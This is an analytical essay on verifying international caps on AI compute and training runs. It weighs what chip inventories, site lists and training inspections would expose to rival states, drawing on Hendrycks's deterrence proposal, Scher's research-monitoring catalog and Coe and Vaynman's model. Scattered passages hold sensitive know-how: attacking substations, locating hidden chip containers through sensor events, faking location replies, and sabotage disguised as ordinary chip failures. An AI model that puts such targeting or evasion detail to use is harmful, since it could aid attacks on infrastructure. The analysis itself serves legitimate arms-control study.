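A rival that knew the count could estimate how soon a new model might appear after the state decided to race, and therefore how long it had to respond. But 29 days is a minimum, possible only if the state can use every chip for one job. The rival could also estimate how many copies of a finished model the state could run at once, for example to search for weaknesses in military networks.

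A list of chips by type would also show whether a state's chips are better suited to training new models or to running existing ones. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 sold elsewhere, but with plenty of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts China's 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running existing models.

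A count would also show where the chips came from. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers have brought between about 194,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents into China, with a median estimate of 452,000. If China declared them honestly, the United States would learn how many chips had evaded its export controls. If the inventory listed serial numbers, American investigators could also work out which sales to look into.

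### What the other entries add

Ownership records would help a rival decide which companies to infiltrate or pressure. They would also show which private chips a government could take over in a crisis. Ownership alone can make a site a target. During its war with the United States, Iran announced on March 31, 2026, that it would target American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

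Network links determine which chips can work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that advances in distributed training will let many data centers act as one, so ten linked sites with 100,000 chips each might come close to a single site with a million. Satellites can't show whether the sites are linked. A rival that knew about the links could better estimate the state's largest possible training run, and would know which cables to tap or cut.

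Power records show what would shut a site down. Epoch AI uses American air-quality permits to count data centers' backup generators, and reports that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than they need at full load. An attacker could stop much of the work at such a site by destroying its substation.

Daley points out that a rival may learn from outages how reliable a country's computing is. American officials would find China's records especially useful. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well Huawei's chips perform in practice and whether Chinese engineers can repair smuggled Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help.

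Utilization records reveal spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates that the sites it covers typically draw 60–80% of their maximum power, because of idle time and maintenance. Exact figures would show how much extra work a state could take on before it had to cut off paying customers. If commercial use suddenly fell across many sites, a rival might conclude that the state was mobilizing, which the state's armed forces would want to keep secret.

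Verifying a cap on a state's total stock of computing hardware does not require records of outages or utilization, so negotiators could leave both out. An annual inventory would also reveal much less about a state's plans than continuous reporting would.

### A list of sites as a list of targets

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power delivery (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The attacks forced the sites offline and interrupted services including banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

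Iran's reasons for choosing these sites are uncertain. Iranian state media cited the Bahrain site's support for the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). An article in The Conversation (2026) suggests that Iran may have hit them because it could, since commercial data centers are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own. In either case, Iran did not need information from arms inspections to find them.

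Besides addresses, a declaration would show which sites matter most, which an attacker with few missiles needs to know. Of the 96 data centers in one version of Epoch AI's list, the five largest had about 26% of the combined power capacity. An official inventory would give a similar ranking for a whole country, with exact figures, and would include sites too small or too well hidden for outsiders to find.

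Locations are useful to a rival in peacetime too. Harack and colleagues note that locations can help someone plan a cyberattack, and that a spy could use them to find staff to recruit. They expect armed forces that depend on AI to refuse to let a rival know where all their chips are.

### Inspection backed by the threat of attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, base a proposal on this vulnerability. They argue that a state will disable a rival's AI project if it expects the rival to gain a monopoly on superintelligence or lose control of it. If both sides know this, neither should attempt such a project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

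The attacks they describe start with spying and covert tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally missiles. A state could put its chips underground to protect them, but they estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one. They would like states to agree not to do this, so that both sides stay vulnerable.

They also want states to open their data centers to inspection, and think the threat of attack gives each state the leverage to demand this of the others. Inspections would help a government distinguish a data center used to pursue superintelligence from one that only serves consumers, which it could then leave alone.

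The inspecting state would use what it learned to decide what to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an open deal fails if inspections make conflict too attractive to the inspecting state. Inspectors would identify the sites worth destroying, and that information would be just as useful in a war over Taiwan. Outage records could also help an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest attacks that make chips fail more often, and note that training is unpredictable enough to conceal many kinds of tampering. A rival with the records would know how many failures the operators considered normal, and could later check whether its sabotage had worked.

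Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that inspections would change little, because they believe data centers are already exposed and mutual vulnerability is the default. The strikes in the Gulf support this view for large commercial sites, but it is less convincing for small, hidden or military ones.

The threat of attack might also help enforce a cap. A government that could disable an undeclared data center within days would need less warning than one that could respond only by building up its own computing. But a state that feared such an attack would have good reason to scatter and hide its chips, making the cap harder to verify.

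Hendrycks and colleagues also advise building large data centers in remote areas, so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city. That would save lives in an attack, but a leader might also be more willing to order one if fewer civilians were at risk. Harack and colleagues join the earlier call to keep AI sites away from military ones, because an inspector learns little from walking past racks of AI chips but may learn a lot from a glance at a new weapon. A remote site used only for AI would satisfy both recommendations, but it would be easy to find and would lack the protection of a military base.

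### Monitoring chips without knowing where they are

Harack and colleagues propose a way to monitor military chips without revealing their location. Experts from both states would examine the chips and install them in a shipping container fitted with sensors that detect tampering. The owner could then take the container anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that the owner was using the chips within the rules. The owner would route this data through its own network to hide where it came from. If contact was lost for longer than agreed, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

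They describe three weaknesses:

- **The data may give away the location.** A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note when each container's sensors registered it. A few such events from different places would be enough to locate the container. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but less precise sensors might also miss tampering.
- **Nobody can repair the chips on site.** The owner would have to tolerate failures or return the container. At the rate of interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a container of 100 chips would have one about every three weeks, though many would not need a repair.
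- **Armed forces may refuse to share detailed data.** They might accept only summaries, which would support a more limited agreement.

Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. It also covers only the chips that a state puts into containers, so a rival would still have to look for chips kept elsewhere.

A less ambitious option is for chips to report only their general location. A chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal must be within 1,000 kilometers. This could show that the chip was still in the right country without identifying the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted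 the chip's secret key could fake the reply.

States could also reveal locations gradually. Each would hand over a cryptographically sealed list of its sites, which it could not alter later, and open individual entries when challenged. This would avoid giving a rival the whole target list at once. But a false entry could go unnoticed until it was challenged, so Harack and colleagues think the challenges should ideally be random or chosen by the rival.

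### How much is already public

A declaration reveals little to a rival that can already find the same information, and outsiders are finding more of it. When Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* appeared in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By December 2026, its coverage had reached 46%.

| Entry in the inventory | What outsiders can already learn | What a declaration would add |
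|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Estimates from sales, good for American companies and rough for China | Exact totals, including smuggled and classified chips |
| Location | Many of the largest American sites, few Chinese ones | Small, hidden and military sites |
| Owner | Owners of most chips, but often not who uses them | Owners of the remaining chips |
| Networking | Very little | Which sites can share a run |
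| Power | Estimates from images and permits | Exact capacity and weak points |
| Outages | Occasional company reports | Failure rates for the whole country |
| Utilization | Rough averages | Spare capacity and sudden changes |

American companies reveal a great deal because they report to investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* uses their disclosures and analysts' estimates to attribute about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google alone, roughly a quarter of the world total. If Google could use them all at once, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six days. xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has 1.475 million by Epoch AI's count and would need about 20 days. A Chinese official can make these calculations without information from the US government. It is harder to learn who uses the chips, because cloud companies often keep secret which customers rent which data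 centers.

Outsiders know less about China. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of Epoch AI's database were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Outsiders can still follow a known site closely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a data center in Inner Mongolia building by building. It concludes that one building was in operation by May 2026, partly because its cooling fans were turning and cars were parked outside. It estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

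ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much computing China's models need, is nearly the same. About a million of the 2.8 million are in foreign data centers, which Chinese users can only reach remotely, leaving about 1.8 million in China. A reader's comment on the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit precision, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

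A declaration would replace that range with a single number, which would matter more to a rival that fears larger training runs. Using every chip, China would need between 6 and 16 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and few military plans would depend on the difference. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take two to five months, and a government deciding how quickly to respond would want to know whether it had closer to two months or five.

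### Commercial and classified chips

Much less is public about the chips that armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and the boundary between military and commercial computing isn't clear. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud and did not disclose whether the March strikes affected its work. A list of commercial sites could therefore include some that the military depends on, even if the list didn't mark them as such.

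A national total can also reveal the number of classified chips by subtraction. Suppose a state declared 12 million H100-equivalents, and outsiders could place 11.5 million of them in commercial data centers. A rival would know that at most 500,000 were in classified ones, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. Outsiders have so far located too few of the world's chips for this calculation to reveal much. As they locate more, less about commercial sites will remain secret, but a declared total will reveal more about classified ones.

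The parties could exempt some sites from inspection, but Harack and colleagues note that the number and size of the exemptions might show how much computing goes to military AI. If the cap excluded classified chips, each state would have an obvious way to evade it by classifying the chips above its limit.

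## Listing what inspecting a training run reveals

To check a cap on training runs, inspectors need records of the training itself as well as a chip count. Those records also show how a developer makes its models. A rival that learned these methods could use them to train better models of its own, including forbidden ones.

### What an inspector might ask to see

Most frontier models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math problems, and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. Both stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. A cap on FLOP would have to count the computation used in both stages.

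An inspector would start with the size of the run. Pretraining takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token, a token being a word or part of one. If a developer declares 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

just under a limit of 10²⁶. Anyone who checks that sum learns both numbers. The number of weights indicates what the model costs to run, and the number of tokens shows how much data the developer has managed to gather.

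The declaration could be false, so the inspector would want evidence for it. Logs record which chips were working, how fast they ran, and what went wrong. They may also list abandoned experiments, which a rival could then avoid repeating. The training code would help confirm that the logs describe the declared run, but it also contains the developer's methods. An inspector could count the tokens in the training data, but access to that data would also reveal to a rival what the developer had collected, bought or generated and how it filtered the result.

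Developers also save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An inspector with two checkpoints could test whether the declared training leads from one to the other. But a checkpoint from the last days of a run is nearly as useful to a rival as the finished model.

Chips training one model together constantly exchange results, so the traffic between them helps distinguish training from ordinary use. The traffic pattern also gives clues to how the developer divides a model among thousands of chips, which is a hard engineering problem. Inspectors might want to interview staff too, since an engineer can explain a gap in the logs, but the interviews may show a rival whom to recruit.

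### Secrets that a rival can copy

A rival that learns a chip count can plan better, but it doesn't get any chips. If it obtains a model's weights, it can run the model the same day on suitable hardware. Training methods take longer to use, because the rival has to train a model with them, but they can improve every model it makes afterwards.

The risk of an inspection also depends on how easily an inspector could carry a secret out. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, so no inspector can memorize them, and guards can search visitors for storage devices. By contrast, the idea behind a better training method may fit in a sentence, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

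The table ranks what inspectors might see by how much harm a leak would probably do, worst first. The order is a judgment, and the second row might belong above the first if the rival has plenty of chips.

| Secret | What a rival would gain | Could an inspector memorize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights and late checkpoints | A working model at once | No |
| Training code and data recipes | The ability to build similar models and improve on them | The main ideas, yes |
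| Training data and reinforcement learning tasks | Material to train on | No, but a description would help |
| Experiment logs and research plans | Knowledge of what failed and what comes next | In part |
| Staff names and skills | People to recruit or pressure | Yes |
| Chip traffic | Clues to the model's design | Only rough patterns |
| Size and results of the run | A forecast of the next model | Yes |

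Even the last row has some value to a rival. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Anthropic's chief science officer replied 12 days later with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share such data, and that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

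A loss curve shows the results of a company's methods but not the methods themselves. Chinese developers can now study both curves, and two leading American companies decided that was acceptable. Either company seems much less likely to publish its training code.

### What algorithmic know-how is worth

Algorithmic know-how therefore looks like the most sensitive information that AI verification could expose. Inspectors of a training run are likely to encounter it and could take it away unnoticed, and once it leaks, its owner can't make it secret again. But it is that sensitive only if it is very valuable and the rival wouldn't soon have learned it anyway.

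One indication of its value is how quickly AI gets cheaper. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

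If better methods caused the whole fall, and training models became more efficient as fast as running them did, a developer six months ahead in methods would get about 3.6 times as much out of each chip (the square root of 13). A rival with a million H100-equivalents would gain as much from learning those methods as from adding 2.6 million chips.

That is almost certainly too high, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and prices also reflect competition. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

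Other ways of measuring give very different answers. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found from 21,024 posted prices that the price of AI of a given quality roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason. If the halving came only from better methods, a six-month lead would multiply the value of each chip by about 1.4, and the rival with a million chips would gain the equivalent of 440,000 more.

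Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress directly by training small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so the combined reduction was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is close to Zhu's result, although the two studies measure different things.

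A state hosting inspectors should therefore guard its data recipes at least as carefully as its code. But the experiment's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about seven hours. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that new designs have been valuable mainly for making larger runs possible.

Their experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov reports that in models whose weights are public, capability scores at a fixed pretraining loss have risen about half as fast as the best scores overall, but he isn't sure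 the same is true of closed models. If it is, a company that protected only its pretraining methods would leave much of its know-how exposed.

OpenAI's record suggests that the value of know-how can also change suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If loss was measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

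New methods may not explain all of this. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used far more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI measured the losses on a small amount of text. Even if gw is right, the methods are no less worth stealing, because a rival that copied them in February would have obtained two years of OpenAI's research at once.

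Efficient training methods would also help a cheater. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes an AI company's unpublished recipe for training a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less computing. The run used roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half as much as GPT-3's. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, far too small for satellites to find, could complete it in less than five days. Without the recipe, the site would need more than seven months to train a comparable model, which would give monitors some chance of hearing about it. If inspectors of a declared run brought such a recipe home, their own government's undeclared runs would be harder to catch.

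### How fast methods spread without inspectors

A leak shortens the leader's advantage only by the time it saves the rival. If the rival would have learned a method from a conference paper next spring, inspectors who reveal it now save the rival a few months.

Many methods spread quickly. Everything Patel and Han tested was public, so any country with enough chips could have achieved that 44-fold gain. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, so stolen weights would lose much of their value within about a year. But capabilities can spread faster than methods, because anyone can run a downloaded model without learning how its developer trained it.

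Methods can also spread when researchers change jobs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 study by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. A rival that has already stolen a company's code would learn less from an inspection, though it might still find out which of the stolen methods the company uses.

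Magic is far ahead of the open models, so some know-how evidently doesn't spread. Scher thinks that without leaks or publication by the leading companies, outsiders would have to rely on open-source work perhaps several months behind. The claim about the sensitive core therefore holds in a limited form. Methods are the secret inspectors of a training run are most likely to learn, but they usually give a head start of months rather than a permanent lead.

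How much a rival could do with that head start depends partly on its chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help more in larger runs. In Davidson's invented example, a design that saves only about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Leaking such a method would do little for a small country but a great deal for a superpower, the sort of state that would be party to a cap.

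### When a cap reaches research

A cap on hardware or FLOP becomes less effective as methods improve, so some proposals, including the draft treaty on superintelligence that Scher helped write, would also restrict AI research. In a 2026 study, Scher examines how governments could check compliance but does not settle which research to forbid.

Research is hard to monitor because it needs so little hardware. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. At the rate used earlier, eight H100s would perform that much computation in under four days. Researchers need more computing to test whether an idea works at full scale, so monitors have a better chance of detecting those tests. But Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

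Monitors would therefore have to watch people and code as well as chips. Scher's catalog lists 28 mechanisms. Eight deal with secret projects, 12 with organizations that declare themselves, five with what declared chips are doing, and three with keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, encourage compliance but don't verify it.

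Scher orders the mechanisms within each group by their overall costs and benefits, not by how many secrets they would expose. On that measure, the most intrusive are probably:

- full-time auditors inside AI companies
- review of all production and research code
- monitoring software on employees' computers
- software that reads what users ask a model and what it answers

The last of these would affect many organizations besides AI developers, since banks and intelligence agencies are among the users. Scher also lists international search warrants and lie detector tests for officials who might know of a secret project.

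Some of these measures have precedents, but not between rivals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but they are inspecting plants in their own country. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but none has ever done so.

Relying on whistleblowers exposes much less. Scher calls this approach minimally invasive and suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. Companies could also submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions attesting that no forbidden research is under way. These statements would expose almost nothing, but Scher expects them to fail against a competent cheater.

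A limit on research faces a harsher tradeoff than one on hardware. Eight chips are much easier to hide than a data center, so inspectors need more access for the same chance of detection. They also have to examine the know-how itself, because they can't judge whether an experiment is legal without understanding it, whereas they can count racks of chips without learning what runs on them. In the earlier model's terms, monitoring starts with a low τ, and raising τ comes with a high s.

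Scher especially values having inspectors review large training runs for novel methods, so that a secret project couldn't use declared data centers to scale up its discoveries. But a reviewer can recognize a new method only by comparing it with the old ones, so a company with unpublished methods from before the agreement would have to register them or risk being accused of cheating. Scher would have software check the code and report only violations, though both governments would have to trust the software.

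A stricter rule might expose less. If a deal banned all new training on large clusters, monitors would only have to tell training apart from the use of existing models, and would not need to understand how the training works. If the deal permitted some research, someone would have to sort the permitted experiments from the forbidden ones. Even under the stricter rule, monitors would still miss small experiments at hidden sites.

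Automating research makes it both easier and harder to verify limits without exposing secrets. Scher notes that governments can watch AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face in watching people. But if AI does most of the research, a secret project won't need many scientists who might reveal it. The logs of a declared project would also reveal far more, because they could contain every idea the AI considered and every result it obtained.

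### The case for publishing the research

Plan A, the US–China deal proposed in the July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, would give up most of these secrets. *AI 2040* describes algorithmic secrets as extremely difficult to protect from a determined state, so the deal would make nearly all frontier research public and concentrate on guarding the weights. Companies would develop new models only in research data centers that both governments monitor. Anyone could request the code and experiment records, but the weights, some of the data and some of the settings would stay inside the data centers.

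Plan A would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second to help keep the weights from leaking. At that rate, ten megabytes of code would get out in ten seconds, but a terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days. Since 12 days isn't long, much of the protection depends on a second rule requiring a public database to keep a copy of everything that leaves. Because of that record, a smuggler would have to disguise the weights well enough to fool anyone who looked.

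The case for making the research public goes beyond secrecy. Outside scientists could check whether a company's safety claims were sound, and governments would not depend for technical advice on the companies they regulate. Companies would have less reason to race for better methods if competitors got them immediately. Anyone misusing a monitored data center would have to deceive the public as well as a few overworked auditors. Companies and governments would also find it harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

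How much a leader would lose by being open depends on how much would leak anyway. Plan A very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if research were public, and 47% if researchers and auditors worked inside a guarded campus but could come and go. The estimate drops to 14% only if they can't leave or communicate with the outside.

Suppose a leader's private methods make each of its chips four times as productive as its rival's. If the leaks removed those shares of the lead, measured on a logarithmic scale, the advantage would shrink to 3.3 times with the sealed campus, 2.1 times with the guarded one and 1.6 times with public research. The leader would then lose less by publishing than it first appears, because much of the advantage already leaks from the guarded campus. But these percentages are guesses, and a leader that trusted its own security would expect to lose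 much more by publishing.

The leader would also be helping more than one rival. Plan A says published methods would probably reach secret projects, and it proposes to deal with this mainly by limiting how many new methods anyone develops. It predicts opposition from much of the US executive branch and from the leading AI companies, whose main protection against competitors is their methods.

Openness would remove one of the main objections to inspecting a training run, since inspectors can't steal methods that everyone already has. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it lowers s. But the leader has to give up its secrets in advance, and can't get them back if its rival cheats or the deal collapses.

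## Weighing which state loses more from inspection

Publishing AI research would hurt the leading state most, because it has more unpublished methods to give away. A chip count could hurt the trailing state more. It has less for a rival to copy, but inspectors may find that it is weaker than others thought.

### Losing by keeping a promise

Suppose two states are dividing a total of 10, as in the earlier example. The leader expects to get 7 from a race if its rival is weak and 4 if its rival is strong, and it thinks both cases are equally likely. Racing is then worth 5.5 on average, so the leader accepts a deal that gives it 5.8. Inspectors then report that the rival has kept every promise and is weak. Racing is now worth 7 to the leader, so the rival must concede another 1.2 to keep the leader in the deal.

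The rival would also have less bargaining power in other disputes, because the leader would know how little it had to fear. Allies who relied on the rival's protection might start to doubt it. A state that is complying with the limits can therefore still have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

### Britain's bare cupboard

Britain was in this position at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932. France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still the weaker power. In a memorandum that Coe and Vaynman quote, the British Admiralty objected that inspectors might discover the size of Britain's stocks of war material. Some had fallen to a level the Admiralty considered dangerous, and it accepted the danger only because other countries did not know about it. It also feared that the stocks of certain materials would reveal parts of Britain's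 defense plans.

Ministers discussed the problem on June 19, 1933. Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, who was in charge of the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". He had been a delegate to the conference, according to Hansard (1932), the record of parliamentary debates.

The ministers were worried about France as well as Germany. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack. The minutes record the argument that permanent inspection would show France that this promise was "of no use at all". France had asked for inspectors so that it could learn about Germany, but they would have revealed that Britain could not protect France.

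Britain's naval decline was public knowledge. A Commons motion of November 1932, recorded in Hansard, called further one-sided cuts to the navy dangerous. Foreigners could count the ships but not see what was in the storehouses. Similarly, a rival looking at AI data centers from above can see the buildings but can't tell whether the chips inside work.

Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance to inspection for the failure of attempts at general disarmament. They probably give it too much weight, because Germany, by then under Hitler, walked out of the conference in October 1933. The British papers are better evidence about motive. Britain was not planning to cheat, and the papers show its officials refusing inspection because the country was weak.

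### Why strong states hide too

A rival can't safely conclude from such a refusal that a state is weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) starts from a puzzle about the Korean War. In late 1950 China wanted to stop American-led forces from taking over North Korea, and a visible army might have deterred them. China instead secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country. American commanders estimated they faced at most 70,000, launched an offensive on November 24, and suffered a crushing counterattack.

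In Slantchev's model, one state makes a demand. The other can accept it, or reject it and then decide whether to mobilize extra forces for the war that follows. Suppose that mobilizing costs a tenth of what is at stake. It cuts a strong opponent's chance of winning from 70% to 50%, and a weak opponent's from 40% to 35%. These numbers are invented, but with them mobilizing pays only if the probability that the opponent is strong is at least

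(0.10 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 1/3.

A strong state will win 70% of the time instead of 50% if its rival puts the chance that it is strong below one in three. To look weak, it may ask for less in negotiations than it could get. Inspectors would take this advantage away.

Weak states can also gain from a rival's confusion about their forces. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) gives the example of the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. The Allies persuaded German commanders that a large army, which did not exist, was ready to attack Greece, and Germany moved forces away from Sicily. A state with few AI chips might similarly want its rival to spend heavily on defending against AI-run cyberattacks that the weaker state could not carry out.

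A strong army can sometimes prove its strength easily. During the American Civil War, a Confederate general let a Union commander ride along his lines and count the guns, and the Union commander surrendered without another battle. In Lindsey's model, both strong and weak states may still prefer to conceal what they have, because an uninformed enemy prepares for the wrong attack. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, likewise find that states benefit from keeping each other uncertain about their military capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

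Slantchev's argument also casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a state will reveal a successful arms buildup at once to get a better bargain. A state that had secretly trained a much stronger AI system might hide it until it could use it by surprise. The inspecting state would then learn of the violation later than Coe and Vaynman assume, and successful cheating would be worth more.

### What inspectors might find in China

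China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, including chips that China made itself.

Knowing the true size of China's compute stock would help American analysts work out how much of its hardware was idle, in reserve or broken, as well as whether China could do a large training run. ChinaTalk estimates from the needs of China's models that the stock is at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate reaches 2.8 million only if the whole fleet is assumed to do useful work 20% of the time, and at 40% it would be 1.4 million.

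China's AI chip production looks stronger when measured by number of chips than by computing power. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship about 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025 and about 13% of the world market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make 1.5 million chips this year. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents expected from Nvidia.

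Even Huawei's output depends partly on foreign components. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough of it. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

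This complicates proposals to track chips from the factory onward. Inspectors at a Chinese chip factory would be well placed to learn how quickly the foreign memory was running out. They might also learn where it came from, since a teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip identified parts from Taiwan and South Korea. The United States could then use this information to target its export controls more precisely. China might lose part of its chip supply because it had admitted inspectors, even if it was complying fully with an AI cap.

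#### Chips that evaded export controls

Smuggled chips present the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. This median is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newest types. Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling remains undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling.

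An honest inventory would reveal the rest, and it could embarrass Beijing by identifying who uses the chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers and found that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

China could leave the smuggled chips out of its declaration, but that would violate the agreement. At the rate used earlier, 660,000 undeclared H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 44 days. American intelligence could not tell whether China was hiding the chips to protect its suppliers or to train a forbidden model. Washington could offer an amnesty for chips imported before the agreement, but it would still have learned which smuggling routes to close.

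#### Models and the reasons for the gap

Inspectors would learn less from the performance of Chinese models, because anyone can already test them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months. CAISI believes the gap is widening, but independent measurements cited in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* show it roughly steady.

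Outsiders have a harder time telling why the gap is so small despite the large difference in computing power. Chinese developers may have unusually efficient methods. They may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which Dodge and Hochberg consider almost certain in DeepSeek's case. Inspectors with access to the training data could find out. If copying explained much of China's progress, American companies would have a reason to restrict access to their models and keep racing.

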